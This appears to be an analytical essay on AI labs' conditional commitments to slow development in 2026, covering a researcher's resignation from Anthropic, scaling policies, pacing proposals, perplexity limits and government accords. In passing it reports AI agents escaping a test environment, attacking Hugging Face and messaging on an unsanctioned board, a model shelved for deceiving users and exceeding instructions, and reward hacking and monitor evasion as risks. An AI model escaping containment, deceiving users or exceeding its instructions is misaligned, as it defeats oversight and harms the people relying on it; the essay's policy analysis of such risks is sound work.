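In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises, he called Anthropic's safety efforts genuine. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. His complaint was that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners". He believed that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about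 OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify continuing.

Coxon announced his departure in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He called entering the race an arrogant gamble that a private company has no right to take. He argued that anyone who hurries to solve alignment in the middle of a race should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better path, and he thought there was one. AI agents had recently attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and he believed that such warnings had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

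The speed of the work also alarmed Coxon. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that he later called a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors an important factor in his decision. The slide shows pre-training becoming more efficient at an increasing rate between July 2024 and October 2026, which means that the company needs less and less computing power to train the same model. Coxon believed that AI was close to making such improvements by itself. The slide is weak evidence for anyone else, since its vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote calls the points approximate and illustrative. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures, but he is keeping to his confidentiality agreement.

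Before leaving, Coxon considered a job like the ones Carlsmith had defended. He turned it down because, as he says in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Kutz's theory can explain that feeling. A safety researcher takes part in the race, even if his own research makes it less dangerous, because he helps the company release models that people will trust and buy. Carlsmith could accept this and still think the research is worth doing despite the complicity.

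Coxon's old job is much easier to give up with a clear conscience. Even if he was hard to replace, his departure didn't reduce safety research and only slightly slowed the improvement of Anthropic's models. That slowdown harms people only if it matters that Anthropic stays ahead of someone worse.

He admitted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He wanted to persuade others, and asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". His post drew more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why so many earlier warnings had attracted less attention. One reason may be that colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger did, as did Samuel Marks,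 who leads another research team at Anthropic and wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried. Both men still worked there, so the post owed some of its credibility to people who had chosen to stay.

Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling anyone what to do. The complaint was fair as it applied to readers who don't run an AI laboratory, though Coxon's thread did mention agreements between companies and a possible temporary ban on making models more capable. Coxon has since been more specific. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify as the council considered AI safety bills. In November he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors, and said Anthropic should refuse to build such AI. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he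 told AFP (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). He plans to work for a non-profit.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. But he kept valuable shares in OpenAI. In November he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

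Carlsmith and Coxon agree that the technology could kill everyone, that Anthropic is more careful than most and that companies should slow down together. Carlsmith decided ten months before Coxon, before the attack on Hugging Face, and may have had less reason to expect an agreement. They also had different jobs to accept or refuse, so both may have chosen well. Carlsmith chose wrongly if the principles he helps to write have little effect on how Claude behaves, or if he could have done more for a treaty. Coxon's decision to stop making models more capable looks sound even if he persuades nobody, but his decision to turn down safety work is harder to defend unless campaigning achieves more than that work would have.

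## Setting conditions on building or on holding back

Joe Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, who gave one up, both wanted the leading AI companies to slow down together. According to premise 5 of the defence, no such course does better than simply taking part. A developer who relies on that premise has to show that every option between building freely and walking away is unavailable or useless, and by late 2026 there were many such options to rule out.

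Most of the options involve a *conditional commitment*, a promise to hold back, or to stop, under stated conditions. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows why such a promise is attractive. With their payoffs, a country that holds back alone gets 0, and unconditional restraint is better than racing only if the rival's chance of racing is below about 89%. A country could instead promise to hold back only while its rival does. If it can detect a breach at once, it can race when the rival races and get 1 instead of 0, so the promise never does worse than racing. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches in time, the promise is still better than racing when the rival's chance of racing is below 94%.

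This assumes that starting late costs nothing and that somebody can tell what the rival is doing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy always allowed exceptions. At first, it allowed them only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

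Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

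So Anthropic gave up the promise because of what its competitors might do, though by its own account they weren't doing it at the time. Changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But the old policy already had an exception for careless competitors, and Anthropic could have waited to use it until one appeared.

Williams and Freund report a better reason. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any promise has this flaw if its maker also decides when it applies. That seems to me more a reason to let someone else decide than to drop the promise.

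Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

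A model counts as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation developers usually describe when they explain why they have to build.

Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed as well. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if others were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Suppose Anthropic departs from its starting point only when it is 80% sure that the exception applies, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that its competitors have adequate safeguards. It would have paused under the old policy, but it continues under the new one. The evidence also has to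 cover every competitor. If there are four, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, there is a 66% chance that all of them are. And if several companies adopt the same rule, they can all continue indefinitely while waiting for each other, without any of them breaking a promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admitted to high risk would get much less attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to accept it partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it is going ahead. But Anthropic mostly reviews its own reports, since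 the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The board can also rewrite the policy.

### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would remove the main danger in the race models, because a developer that has joined its rival doesn't have to cut corners to beat it. On Amodei's timetable, that condition may be met soon. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

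OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, much like Anthropic's old exception, lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement is a useful check because two companies with such clauses could otherwise lower their standards in turn, each reacting to a rumour about the other.

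In 2026 OpenAI held back several times without waiting for other developers to do the same. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding them) and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

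A leading company can therefore give up a release while its competitors keep selling. OpenAI gave up fairly little, though, because it had a replacement within weeks and few customers want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported that both were among the model's problems. It would be harder for a company to stop a model that is safe enough to sell but too dangerous to build on.

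### What a delay costs

Promises to hold back get more expensive to keep as more money depends on going ahead. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. Investors who paid for fast growth will lose money if the company stops growing, and so will employees who own shares.

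Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, and that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects are continuing. The delay is hard to reconcile with the February reasoning, because Anthropic has now slowed down a little without waiting for its competitors.

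The newsletter Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. It adds in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

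The share sale gives outsiders more reason to believe Anthropic, because a company that lies to investors can be sued. That is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic really moved something. An earlier delay probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months.

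### Amodei's change of mind

Joint restraint could achieve more than any of these delays, because nobody would fall behind. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It was not binding, but Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

In January Amodei argued that nobody could stop AI development, and he wanted regulation to start with disclosure. By September he thought companies had to slow down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents in that attack escaped from their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

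He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He may have been right both times, since a delay can be nearly worthless in one year and very valuable three years later.

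His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

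At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress to turn much of this into law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Regulators could block training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

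How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much of its research AI does. Suppose a new model arrives every six months. Researchers work twice as fast with the newest model as with no AI, and one and a half times as fast with the previous one. A 90-day wait makes them use the older model about half the time, so their average speed falls by one-eighth, from 2 to 1.75 times their speed without AI. Now suppose AI can build its own successor in ten days. With the wait, each generation takes 100 days instead of ten. On these invented figures, the wait slows research fairly little while AI is only helping and a great deal once AI can do the work alone, which is when people would most need the time.

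Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Safety and security research are exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

### Limiting how well models predict text

OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit capability itself. In late November, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability levels they won't exceed until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. In an OpenAI statement on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's.

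Pachocki's main measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct next three words. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called *loss*.

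Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss would make a poor limit by itself because it doesn't count what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures he gave for OpenAI's older models, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much loss leaves out. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

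| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue a high score by any means. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before companies use the models to build successors.

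A limit on perplexity might still slow progress a good deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight models with similar perplexity and found that their capability had risen about 52% as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take almost two years. But the estimate is very uncertain (35% to 75%), and companies would presumably put more effort into the kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

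Developers might also cheat to get around a limit on how well a model may predict text in pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They think the limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

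Nobody has yet said what the limit should be. Pachocki did not give an initial level or a start date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, and Altman and Brockman did not give a number or say who would enforce it. When OpenAI suggested a yearly limit in 2023, it also proposed an international authority that could inspect the largest projects.

### What governments have offered

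On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Reuters reports that in December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but hiring one doesn't by itself slow AI development.

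Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, though better definitions could fix that. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

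An American law would not bind China. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement.

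Export controls restrain a rival without its consent. The United States already keeps Nvidia's newest chips from Chinese buyers. Amodei supports three more bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls could preserve an American lead while American companies slow down. But Qian observes that people who want a larger lead also want to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which is the danger a slowdown is meant to avoid.

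| Promise or proposal | Who is bound | What outsiders can check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic | Published reports, and sometimes an outside review | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's charter and 2025 framework | OpenAI | Very little, unless OpenAI announces a change | Bad publicity |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
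| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, for the first step only | What the evaluators report | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier, if it passes | Audits and evaluators' reports | Regulators can block training or release |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nobody yet | Figures that companies choose to publish | Nothing stated |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Whether they hire auditors | No legal penalty |
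| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers in the United States, if it passes | Whatever the new department can inspect | Legal penalties |
| US–China talks | Nobody, beyond a dialogue and a warning channel | Whether the meetings take place | Nothing stated |
| Export controls | Companies that sell chips and equipment | Sales and shipments, apart from smuggling | Legal penalties |

Most of the proposals with serious penalties have not been enacted. Export controls are the exception, and they restrain the rival rather than the people who propose them.

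### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that his company is currently winning the race, so a slowdown might keep it in front.

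These critics are right to worry about a company choosing and paying its own judge. Their argument is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, because the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The leader would also lose the most from the waiting period, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make people safer. But it matters who writes the details, because a limit that didn't restrict today's leaders but stopped anyone from catching up would deserve to be called a cartel.

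Holland & Knight explain that American courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to produce less without asking why they made it, so good intentions might not protect a pact to slow AI down. Companies would run less legal risk by doing safety research together while each sets its own timetable. Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, because the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal. A company can fairly cite antitrust law as a reason not to sign a private pact, but not as a reason to avoid campaigning for legislation.

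### Whether anyone could check, and whether China would agree

Some limits are much easier to check than others. Evaluators inside a company can see which models it is training and what it uses them for, though they depend on the company to show them everything. From outside, inspectors could look for the computing power and electricity that large training runs need, as OpenAI suggested in 2023. But training is becoming more efficient. California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. According to ITHome, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, so a treaty that relied on the same threshold would have missed them.

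Both Trump and Xi rejected Amodei's September proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily comparing the proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some merit, since Amodei wanted American companies to coordinate first. But China Daily also wrote that the two countries should cooperate on risks neither can manage alone, and Chinese regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control. An offer on equal terms might therefore fare better.

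The United States could also slow down somewhat without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change. The delay would give people time to test models before the public got them, but it wouldn't slow progress inside the companies.

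Limiting computing power would slow AI development and shrink America's lead somewhat. ChinaTalk argues that the lead would shrink less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If companies normally quadruple their computing power every year, for example, giving up half of it sets them back by only six months. This is a reason to think that America could slow down modestly on its own and keep its lead, but it doesn't show that America could do so after a halt of several years.

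### What to ask of a conditional commitment

A developer who promises to stop under certain conditions may be offering a real alternative to racing, or may only be describing good intentions. Someone who has to judge the promise can ask:

- What would trigger it? Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely, but Amodei did not say what would convince him. A usable trigger is something that outsiders could recognise. For example, a company might promise not to train a successor until testers had made 100 independent attempts to get the current model past its monitoring and failed every time. That would be decent evidence that such attempts succeed less than about 3% of the time.
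- Who decides whether the condition holds? The judge should have full access and no fear of dismissal by the company. Money from a government or a common fund would be better than a contract with the developer.
- What does it cost to break the promise? If skipping a 90-day wait would earn a company $5 billion, and it has a 50% chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $10 billion makes cheating a bad bet. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. A regulator that can stop a training run has a much stronger threat.
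- When will someone recheck the premises? A promise that depends on competitors should come with a date for finding out what they are doing, and so should a decision to keep building because of them. If Roosevelt had ordered a review of the German bomb every six months, his officials would have had to decide by early 1944 what the Manhattan Project was still for.
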